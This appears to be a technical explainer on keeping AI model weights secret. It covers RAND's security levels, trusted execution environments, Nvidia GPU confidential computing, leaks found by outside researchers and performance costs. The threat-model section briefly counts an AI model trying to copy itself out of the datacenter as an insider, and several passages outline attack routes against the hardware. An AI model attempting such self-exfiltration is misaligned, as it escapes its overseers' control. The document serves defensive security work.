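# Verifiable computation and trusted execution for protecting AI model weights in datacenters

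## Model weights and the parts of a datacenter that can leak them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They are stored in a very large file, and a much shorter description, the architecture, specifies the order in which a computer should multiply and add them. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, so companies that sell access to their models without publishing them try to keep the weights secret. This is harder because the weights have to be on datacenter servers that continuously answer requests from the internet.

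Two techniques might reduce the number of people and parts that must be trusted to keep the weights secret. Trusted execution aims at secrecy by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read. Verifiable computation is easily confused with trusted execution, but it aims at correctness, letting a separate checker confirm that a machine computed a result correctly.

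Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a copied model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training. Leaked weights cannot be recalled, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

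### Size, and why a server has to read the file

According to OpenAI, one of its open-weight models has 116.8 billion weights and takes up 60.8 GiB of disk (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes), which would fit on many phones. About 114.7 billion of the weights take 4.25 bits each, or 60.9 billion bytes in total. If the other 2.1 billion take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 billion bytes, which brings the total to within one percent of the published size.

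Closed frontier models are bigger. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up 4 terabytes. Models still work decently when their weights are rounded to 4 bits each, so RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker will take only the 4-bit version, which for this model is 1 terabyte. A 10-gigabit network link can carry that in about a quarter of an hour.

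Encryption would settle the matter if a chip could work on encrypted weights at full speed. A neural network produces its answer through layer after layer of weighted sums. A layer with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes each output as

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + …

where the W's are the weights. The circuit that multiplies Wᵢ₁ by x₁ needs the actual value of Wᵢ₁; an ordinarily encrypted value gives a meaningless product. Homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes that permit arithmetic on encrypted numbers, gets round this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of inference, the work of running a trained model to get answers.

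Weights can be encrypted in transit and in storage, but they must be decrypted somewhere to be used. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts weights, which are of almost no use offline, with secrets that can stay permanently offline in guarded devices, such as the master keys of the authorities that vouch for websites and the keys to a cryptocurrency reserve.

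### From storage to the GPU

The trusted computing base (TCB) for a security property is the set of components whose failure or compromise can break that property. A component is called "trusted" because it is in a position to do harm, whether or not it deserves trust. The TCB depends on the property. For example, a power supply can stop a server, so it belongs to the TCB for availability, but it cannot reveal the weights, except through exotic eavesdropping.

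A developer might keep an encrypted weight file in cloud storage and run the model on a rented virtual machine with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, without yet using trusted execution. The storage service holds only encrypted data, which is useless without the key. The danger at this stage is an unencrypted copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops.

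Developers usually keep the decryption key in a key management service (KMS), which releases or uses it only under a set policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can find the encrypted file and its key, then grant themselves permission to decrypt with one edit to the policy, without breaking the cipher.

Even if the key service is secure, much more software can read the weights once the serving program obtains the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights unencrypted into main memory. The operating system under the program can read any program's memory. The hypervisor, the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones, runs beneath that operating system, as does the host operating system that the cloud company uses to manage the physical machine. Both can read the memory of every virtual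 machine on the server. A driver, the software through which an operating system controls a device, then copies the weights to the GPUs' own memory, handling every byte.

The GPUs, main processor, network card and disks each run firmware, low-level code stored on the device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, singles out firmware because it implements the other protections. An attacker who can change it can switch off memory isolation and everything that depends on it. RAND calls for source-code audits of all hardware in systems that must withstand attacks by states, and in 2024 it called network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap.

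Most servers also contain a management controller, a small second computer that is easy to forget about. It lets staff restart, reinstall and monitor the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. RAND cites a flaw that let outsiders hijack machines through the remote-management feature of some Intel chips. The flaw had existed for seven years when Intel patched it in 2017. The network can also expose weights. The network card can usually read and write main memory directly, for speed, and the links between GPUs carry the pieces of a model too large for one chip, so Thiergart and colleagues would encrypt those links too. Weights copied by any other component can also leave over the network.

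Some components can leak the weights even though they never handle the weights file. The build system, for example, turns source code into the program that runs on the server. An attacker who controls it can add code that sends the weights elsewhere, and nobody will find that code by reading the source. Attackers have already targeted this layer. RAND's examples include the malicious package that got into the dependencies of PyTorch, a software library that many AI models run on, in December 2022. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk whose speakers found that build tools for Intel's trusted hardware were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network path could have replaced them.

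Administrators at the developer and the cloud company can copy a virtual machine or change a policy, and technicians have physical access to the equipment. The last group is the firms that design and make the chips and circuit boards. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other mechanism.

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disks and long-distance cables. Almost any other part of the path the weights travel can leak them by itself, and a popular model has such a path for every server that holds a copy.

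### Secrecy and correctness

A system loses confidentiality when someone learns a secret and integrity when someone alters data or a computation, so it can lose one without the other. RAND's work on weights addresses theft and leaves model integrity aside as a separate problem.

A server can answer every request correctly and still leak the model's weights. Write the model as f with weights W, so that the correct answer to a request x is f(W, x). The server could return f(W, x) every time while also sending W to a buyer. Checking the integrity of every answer would not detect the leak, because copying the weights doesn't change the answers. Conversely, a server could keep the weights secure but answer requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

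This limits how much a proof of correct computation can help keep weights secret. Integrity still matters for secrecy in two ways. A TEE protects the weights only while it runs the code the owner approved. And where answers are the only thing that can leave a building, checking them closely makes it harder to smuggle weights out inside them. Ideally, the owner would have evidence that the machine did its work and nothing else, which is much stronger than evidence that it did the work.

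### Parties and attackers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner is the user, who wants to keep the request and the answer private. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to assure both of them that it cannot see what they are protecting. Each party has its own trusted computing base (TCB) because each has to guard against different parties.

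A developer with its own datacenter is both model owner and service provider, so its concern shifts from an outside provider to its own staff. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to give up direct access to its own weights from the first stage of training.

A remote attacker breaks in over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password. An insider already has some access. Thiergart mentions an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, and Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the datacenter as a kind of insider. A physical attacker, such as a technician who attaches a probe to the memory, can touch the machine. A cloud company that turned hostile would be the best-placed physical attacker, since it owns the building.

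A state can do all of this at once. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND collected 38 attack vectors and asked experts how likely a single operation using each one was to succeed against an average technology company with commonplace defenses. By their estimates, bribery has at most a 20 percent chance of working for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, 60 to 80 percent for criminal syndicates and similar groups, and more than 80 percent for top-priority state operations. Planting a job candidate appears to be out of reach for criminals but more than 80 percent likely to work for the strongest states. These estimates are rounded impressions. They are better suited to ranking threats than to calculation, because the experts agreed fairly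 well about ordinary hacking but much less about physical and human routes or about what the best attackers can do.

### What RAND asks of trusted hardware

From these attackers RAND derived five security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Independent layers of defense | Role of trusted execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | None specified | None |
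| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | None specified | None |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 | None |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 4 | Confidential computing, when available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the few most capable states | 8 | Weights stay inside specialized tamper-proof devices, or on a completely isolated network |

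SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL4 or below "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and Thiergart guessed informally in May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, although RAND described the technology as nascent and not ready for production. Confidential computing protects data during processing by running the work in an attested TEE, whose hardware signs a statement of which code it is running.

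RAND attaches three conditions to its use at SL4:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The TEE must itself generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must stay inside.
- The TEE must run only code that the owner has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response, and it must have no way to output the weights or the key.

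When RAND wrote, GPUs failed the physical condition because their confidential-computing features did not cover physical attacks. Two years later, in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial vendors still left these attacks out of their threat models. This is a serious gap because the party with the easiest physical access is often the one the owner wants to exclude. The rule about keys excludes the most convenient arrangement, which is to keep the key in the cloud company's own key management service (KMS). Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the rule as effectively requiring a key service inside the TEE, which is hard to build where the TEE has no permanent storage. The rule about code addresses a server that answers correctly but also copies the weights, and it is only as effective as the audit of that code.

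At SL5, the protected hardware holds the weights as well as their key. RAND envisions a device similar to a hardware security module (HSM), the tamper-resistant device in which certificate authorities keep their signing keys, but rebuilt for AI. It would perform only inference and a restricted form of fine-tuning (further training), and the hardware would enforce those limits without relying on signed code alone. RAND expected every production deployment at this level to use such devices but knew of none in existence. The specification mistakenly calls for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard whose highest level is 4.

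RAND appears not to have revised these requirements since. The one revision it records, in June 2024, added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and added to the appendix on attack vectors. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, with its own five-level scale. A later RAND guide page, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, lists products and sets no new conditions for SL4 or SL5. It repeats a claim from Vaultody, a digital-asset storage company, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. That claim is hard to reconcile with what RAND reported about GPUs in 2024, and it is safer to read it as advertising.

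### The strong claim

The most ambitious version of the proposal comes from a commenter in an online forum discussion about securing AI chips. Without protected hardware, the commenter argued, an operator has to trust maintenance staff not to tamper with the equipment and factories not to make hidden additions to the circuit boards. With the right hardware, the commenter said, one would have to trust only TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, and its immediate suppliers. For the rented server above, that would remove the need to trust the storage, the key service, the operating systems, the hypervisor, the drivers, the management controller, the network, the build system and every administrator. The commenter doubted that the industry was competent enough to achieve this, and expected AI chips to have many security flaws.

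On May 3, 2024, a few weeks before RAND announced its report, OpenAI proposed six security measures, the first of which was trusted computing for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). A GPU would prove cryptographically that it is genuine and unmodified. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and the owner could encrypt them for particular GPUs. In the full version, only chips belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. If that worked, the storage, the host and the network would handle only encrypted data, and most of the listed components would no longer be in the trusted computing base (TCB) for secrecy.

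OpenAI did not draw the commenter's conclusion from this. It warned that trusted hardware on ordinary processors had already had vulnerabilities, that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless, and that success was "far from given". It proposed the other five measures, including guarded buildings and strict separation between a cloud company's customers, because it assumed that any single control would fail. RAND built the same assumption into its security levels. SL4 requires four independent layers, each of which must hold even if every other layer fails, and a flawless TEE would supply only one of them.

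The claim also leaves out the chip's designer. TSMC manufactures chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design, and the designer typically writes the firmware and controls the keys that sign it. A more generous reading counts the designer as part of "the chipmaker", and that is the reading worth testing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a longer list of what users still have to trust in the systems that Apple, Google and Meta already run on this principle. The list includes the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. It concerns the privacy of users' requests, and some of it matters less to a model owner, but users and model owners both have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

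## Isolating a model inside trusted processors and GPUs

Software cannot reliably protect a program from the software underneath it. An operating system might include a module that blocks access to the memory that holds the weights, but whoever controls the operating system can load another module that disables it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give this as the reason a TEE needs hardware support. Intel and AMD have added that support to their server processors, and Nvidia has included it in its GPUs since the Hopper generation.

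### How the processor keeps the host out

The processor translates a program's memory addresses into physical locations using tables that the operating system and the hypervisor maintain. On an ordinary server, both can read all of memory because they can point a table entry at any physical location. A processor with a TEE adds a check that they cannot edit. It tracks which pages (blocks of memory, typically 4,096 bytes) belong to the protected program or virtual machine and blocks all other software from reading them.

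Network cards and other devices that read main memory directly must also be restricted. The two main technologies for confidential virtual machines are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both let devices reach only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, as the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains.

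Access control can't stop someone from tapping the wires to the memory chips, so the processor also encrypts the data it sends there. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data with that key on the way out and decrypts it on the way back, so the data is readable only inside the processor. Encryption alone would still let the host replace a new encrypted page with an old one. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP over AMD's older SEV because SEV-SNP guards against tampering with memory.

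Neither barrier would help much if the host could attach a debugger. A TEE disables breakpoints, which pause a program so that someone can look inside it; traces, which record its steps; and performance counters, which count events from which an observer can infer what it is doing. Attestation lets the owner tell a TEE from an imitation. The host's one remaining power is to stop the machine, since none of these protections covers availability.

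### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects part of a single program. The protected part, called an enclave, cannot read a file or open a network connection by itself. Each time it needs the operating system to do so, the processor saves the enclave's state, clears its caches and switches to unprotected code. Programmers originally had to split their software into protected and unprotected parts by hand. Many now run a library operating system, such as Gramine, inside the enclave. This thin layer intercepts the program's requests to the real operating system, handles some of them itself and encrypts whatever goes to disk.

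Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models under both SGX and TDX in *Confidential LLM Inference* and found TDX considerably easier to work with. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, as SEV-SNP does, so ordinary Linux and AI software run in it without changes. Under SGX with the Gramine layer, a program can slow down a great deal if it makes a request that Gramine does not fully support.

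This convenience requires trusting the guest operating system, the one that runs inside the virtual machine. The TCB no longer includes the host's operating system, but it does include this complete second one. The hardware separates the virtual machine from the host but does not separate the programs inside the virtual machine from each other, and the guest operating system can read the memory of every program there. If it has a flaw that a remote attacker can exploit, or if an administrator leaves a login service running, the attacker can get the weights even though the hardware is working as designed.

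This is still an improvement for the model owner, who chooses the guest system and can strip it down to what the model needs. But it takes more care. For example, Gramine encrypts files automatically, while a TDX user has to set up disk encryption.

An owner who wants to use the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs needs a confidential virtual machine, because Gu and colleagues found that the mode works only with one. SGX remains an option for models small enough to run on the main processor. Chrapek and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on one Intel Xeon processor, where SGX reduced speed by 4.8 to 6.2 percent and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7 percent. Part of the TDX slowdown comes from using a virtual machine, which reduced speed by 1.8 to 5.4 percent even without protection.

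Overhead was much higher on two processors, at 12 to 24 percent for TDX and up to 230 percent for SGX. SGX did worse mostly because it treats the memory attached to both processors as one pool and may put all the data in the memory farther from the processor using it. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 did not fit in one processor's share of the memory, and on two processors it generated text more slowly than people read. Protected processors can still be cheaper than confidential GPUs, which cost up to twice as much per token when handling few requests at a time. The two cost the same at 128 simultaneous requests.

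### Following a weight tensor into the GPU

A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the matrix of weights for one layer. Before any tensor moves, the GPU has to start up in its confidential mode, running only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can derive a shared key over a line that others can read. On an H100, the main Hopper GPU, they derive 44 separate keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. After the owner's software has checked the GPU's attestation, the tensor travels as follows:

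1. The encrypted weight file arrives from storage in a shared page of main memory. The host can copy it, but sees only encrypted data.
2. The virtual machine moves the file into its private memory, obtains the file's key from the key management service and decrypts the tensor. Software in the virtual machine can now read the weights. The processor encrypts them again, with the virtual machine's own key, whenever it writes them to the memory chips.
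3. The GPU cannot read private memory. Nvidia's software therefore encrypts the tensor with one of the keys it shares with the GPU and puts the result in a "bounce buffer", another shared page.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted tensor over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. It decrypts the tensor into a protected region of the GPU's memory.
5. The GPU's computing units multiply by the weights. Once they are working in the protected region, the hardware blocks them from any memory outside it.
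6. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU wipes its memory and destroys the keys.

The cipher on the PCIe link, AES-GCM, also protects against tampering. The sender attaches a tag computed from the encrypted data and the key, and the receiver computes its own tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Each side also keeps a running count that enters into the encryption of every message. If an attacker resends a recorded message, the check fails because the receiver's count has moved on. Link encryption matters in practice because researchers have shown that they can reconstruct models by listening to unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic.

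The GPU needs access control too. A host can normally read a GPU's memory and control registers through a window in the PCIe address space, and Nvidia's confidential mode restricts that access with a firewall. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time. The share of fields that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94 percent with confidential mode off to 0.02 percent (1,042 fields) with it on. Nvidia also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health.

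For the rented server of the previous section, this removes the storage, the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the management controller and the network from the TCB for secrecy. The TCB still includes the hardware and firmware of two chip designers (Nvidia, and either Intel or AMD), the guest operating system, Nvidia's drivers and the serving program. The virtual machine is probably the easier of the two TEEs to attack. It holds the decrypted weights before the GPU does and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into it has effectively defeated the GPU's protection as well.

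### Accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves

The virtual machine has access to the decrypted weights only because the GPU cannot decrypt the weight file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator has the key. It can generate the key itself or obtain it from a key management service by presenting its own attestation. Programs on the main processor then pass along encrypted data that they cannot read. These programs need no TEE, and the TCB for the weights no longer includes the guest operating system or the processor's designer.

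Graphcore, a British chip company, and Microsoft Research built an experimental version of this into a commercial AI chip, Graphcore's GC200. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a chip with its own root of trust (the built-in hardware from which attestation starts) and encryption engines that run at the full speed of the PCIe link. Compiler extensions let several parties train a model together without a TEE on the main processor. In tests on a development board with standard training workloads, the protection reduced speed by less than 5 percent. The chip was also up to 17 times faster than confidential computing on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, although an AI chip should be faster than a general-purpose processor at training anyway.

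This arrangement fits RAND's rule that the key must originate in the TEE and stay there, but it is harder to combine with current serving software. Much of that software runs on the main processor, where it turns text into tokens, groups requests and collects each new token. That work can stay on the main processor if only the weights are secret, but it has to move onto the accelerator if users' requests are secret too.

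An operator can also attach an ordinary accelerator, with no confidential mode, to a TEE on the main processor and give that TEE sole use of it. The weights then cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight".

### What Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin encrypt

Nvidia has extended the protection with each generation of GPU, and published descriptions differ on what it covers. The clearest case is NVLink, which links GPUs to each other. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper servers can place eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but that traffic between those GPUs is unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. During serving, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, but software can also send weights over it.

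Sources disagree on whether the GPU encrypts its high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the chip in the same package and holds the weights while the model runs. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 does not encrypt this memory and that Blackwell does. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what Blackwell encrypts includes only the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the protected region by who can access it. They mention keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories" in passing but do not say that the GPU encrypts its memory.

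Speed measurements offer only weak evidence about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell down noticeably, because it was a major source of slowdown on ordinary processors. Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in work that stays on the GPU, so either the encryption adds very little delay or it is absent. A cautious owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted in the memory of both generations until Nvidia states otherwise. To read them there, an attacker would have to open the chip package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its security guarantees.

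| Part | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (72-GPU rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to main processor | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct encrypted access planned | Nvidia describes one protected domain that includes the interconnects |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Part of the same domain, 72 GPUs |
| Memory in the GPU package | Unencrypted, according to Chrapek and colleagues | Sources conflict | "Protected"; method not stated |

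A newer standard called TDISP would remove the need for bounce buffers by letting a GPU that has proved its identity read the virtual machine's private memory directly, over a link that the hardware encrypts. The white paper lists this as an option for Blackwell with a suitable processor. Gu and colleagues found from a recent driver's release notes that both generations still relied on bounce buffers, and that the first supporting code had entered Linux only in February 2026.

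The description of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, comes from marketing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that spans a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states". "Protection" could mean encryption or access control. VentureBeat lists Rubin's NVLink at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, twice Blackwell's figure, so any encryption on those links has to handle twice the traffic.

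### What outside researchers could inspect

Most of what is known about the system's internals comes from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to check it from outside and presented their results at MLSys 2026. They added logging to the parts of Nvidia's driver whose source code is public, and replaced the encryption library that the closed parts call with a modified copy. They compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. Since they also controlled the host, they could read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but its setup allowed only one GPU in a confidential virtual machine.

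The paper's main finding concerns the queues that carry commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor. Nvidia encrypts the content of each command but leaves most of the surrounding data unencrypted, including the message headers and the pointers that mark which message comes next. An attacker first has to find these queues in a very large memory, which is easy because the table that lists their locations starts with its own address. The attacker can check one page after another until one begins with its own address.

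From there the attacker can watch commands come and go, and can sometimes infer a command's type from the number of pieces it takes up. By changing the pointers, the attacker may also be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.

The researchers also found several smaller leaks. They timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the control processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer can infer something about size from timing. The commands that erase GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the signal that reports a finished erasure is unprotected. An attacker could therefore see when memory is being erased and tamper with the completion signal. The GPU's security processor can decrypt but not encrypt, and the researchers could not find out why Nvidia designed it that way.

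None of these findings exposed any weights, but they show that an attacker can tell when the GPU is busy and roughly what it is doing. They also weaken the guarantee that the GPU runs the right commands in the right order. Gu and colleagues reported the findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the remaining data and hiding the differences in timing.

The team could not inspect the main components of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, because those components are closed source. This matters more for a model owner than what the team could inspect, because CUDA copies the weights to the GPU and starts each computation. The team rated the security of this path as unknown. They saw CUDA collect the right keys for encrypted copies in both directions, but they call their account of what happens next "reasoned speculation".

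Asad and Grunseid later found supporting evidence on a Blackwell GPU. When they copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the main processor, the calls they counted to the decryption routine covered 8.44 GiB, so bulk data sent that way seems to be encrypted. However, the weights travel in the opposite direction, and the test doesn't show how CUDA handles the keys.

The GPU's firmware is also closed, and the meaning of the 1,042 register fields that stay readable is not public. Nvidia's conference talk and patents differ on which of the chip's processors handles attestation. The claim that nobody outside can read the weights on their way into the GPU is plausible and fits everything the researchers saw, but it still depends largely on trusting Nvidia.

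### What protection costs in speed

Published figures for the slowdown range from nothing to more than a third. Chrapek and colleagues measured an H100 in 2025. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested the same GPU generation with two newer models in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, and Asad and Grunseid ran a wide range of tests on a server with eight B200s. Nvidia published its own results in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The table gives the loss in throughput, which is the number of tokens or requests the system handles per second.

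| Test | Hardware | Model and serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor, rented from Azure | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4.4 to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, TDX, rented from Google Cloud | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 10.3 to 16.8% (published as 11.5 to 20.2%) |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34 to 39% |
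| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | Under 1% at most loads; worst case 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), modified SGLang | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight; about 15% with short answers |
| Nvidia | B300 server, TDX | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid explain where the time goes. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the main processor sends the GPU a series of commands. In confidential mode every command has to pass through the encrypted channel, which raised the cost of sending one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The encryption of the data itself hardly matters at this stage, because the weights are already on the GPU. To a good approximation,

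added time per token step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

They tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, a widely used serving program. vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, so the formula predicts about 2.2 milliseconds of added time. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Throughput fell by a third at eight simultaneous requests. The percentage loss is smaller with more requests, because each step takes longer while the added time stays the same.

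The remedy is to send fewer commands. The CUDA graphs feature records a sequence of commands so the processor can submit them together. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 4 percent longer when the whole step was in one graph.

Confidential mode also slows serving programs that overlap copying with computation. SGLang, another serving program, normally fetches each finished token from the GPU while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, everything else has to wait for that copy. With Qwen3-8B at 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time instead of 74, and throughput fell by 39 percent. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, and the time per token fell from 8.68 milliseconds back to 5.63, the same as without protection.

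They also fixed a problem with SGLang's tuning software, which uses the GPU's fine-grained timers to pick the fastest version of each computation. Confidential mode disables those timers because they could leak information, so the software was choosing from meaningless measurements. The fix was to read a different clock on the GPU.

Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced the raw bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent and made small writes about four times slower. Users notice this more when the GPUs exchange results more often. The GPUs exchange the most while processing the request, before the first token appears. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4 percent with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers. Splitting each layer over four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94 percent of the throughput.

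Training involves more data exchange, and confidential mode made it 11 to 13 percent slower in two of the three setups tested. The third setup, which rounded numbers to 8 bits, took 24 percent longer. The paper's summary gives only the 10 to 13 percent range.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the overhead is calculated. Wang and colleagues divide the difference in throughput by the throughput with protection, where most people would divide by the throughput without it. In the worst case, their server handled 0.84 requests per second with protection and 1.01 without. They report this as a 20.2 percent gap, although protection reduced throughput by 16.8 percent. Their method would report a one-third loss of throughput as 50 percent.

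Their results are still about twice those of Chrapek and colleagues on the same generation of GPU, and they did not investigate the cause. They used different models, a different cloud and a different kind of confidential virtual machine, with Secure Boot turned off. Unmodified serving software could explain a gap of this size. The state of the GPU could too, since Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16 percent loss that fell to 2 percent after a reboot.

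Wang and colleagues also found that the first token took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive with protection. This number is hard to use because requests seem to have been arriving much faster than the server could handle them. Going by the units in their output, users waited an average of 280 seconds even without protection. More usefully, they found that Qwen3-30B stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests with protection, compared with 40 without. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity as a first guess.

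The Blackwell formula does not explain every result either. Chrapek and colleagues also used vLLM and lost less than 8 percent, even with few requests at a time, where the formula would predict a much larger loss. The GPU generation and software version presumably both matter, but neither team tested the other's combination.

Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings in its own table reach that figure, and the average loss is about 4 percent. In its post, Nvidia also promises results for the time to the first token, but the table omits them. The Blackwell measurements suggest that the slowdown would be largest there.

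Confidential mode seems to reduce performance by a few percent for a well-configured service on one Blackwell server, and sometimes by ten times as much on a standard installation until someone fixes the software. An operator who sees a 35 percent loss on a standard installation might reasonably conclude that the technology is impractical.

### Models that need more than one server

None of these tests covers a model spread over several machines. The largest model tested has 397 billion weights, near the bottom of the range for the largest models of mid-2025, and it ran on a single server. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. The two-trillion-weight model from the previous section would fit in that memory at 4 bits per weight, but at 16 bits it would need at least 22 B200s for the weights alone.

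Confidential mode slows data transfer between GPUs in different servers. Network cards in AI datacenters normally read and write GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that this doesn't work in confidential mode. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's main processor, across the network to the other server's main processor, and then to the other GPU, using the slow encrypted path between processor and GPU at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement of 3 gigabytes per second by this route on H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. The network traffic also needs its own encryption, and they report that this can add up to 90 percent overhead.

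This also affects models that fit on one server. Large services often process requests on some machines and generate the answers on others, so every request requires sending a large amount of intermediate data from the first group to the second. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be difficult in confidential mode but did not measure it.

Nvidia's solution is to extend protection across a whole rack of GPUs. Seventy-two GPUs with as much memory each as a B200 would hold about 13,000 gigabytes, enough for three copies of the two-trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. If Rubin's rack-wide protection works as advertised, most models could stay entirely inside the protected rack. Nvidia promises "near-unencrypted performance" at that scale, but all four speed tests used Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, not Rubin.

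## Attestation and the release of decryption keys

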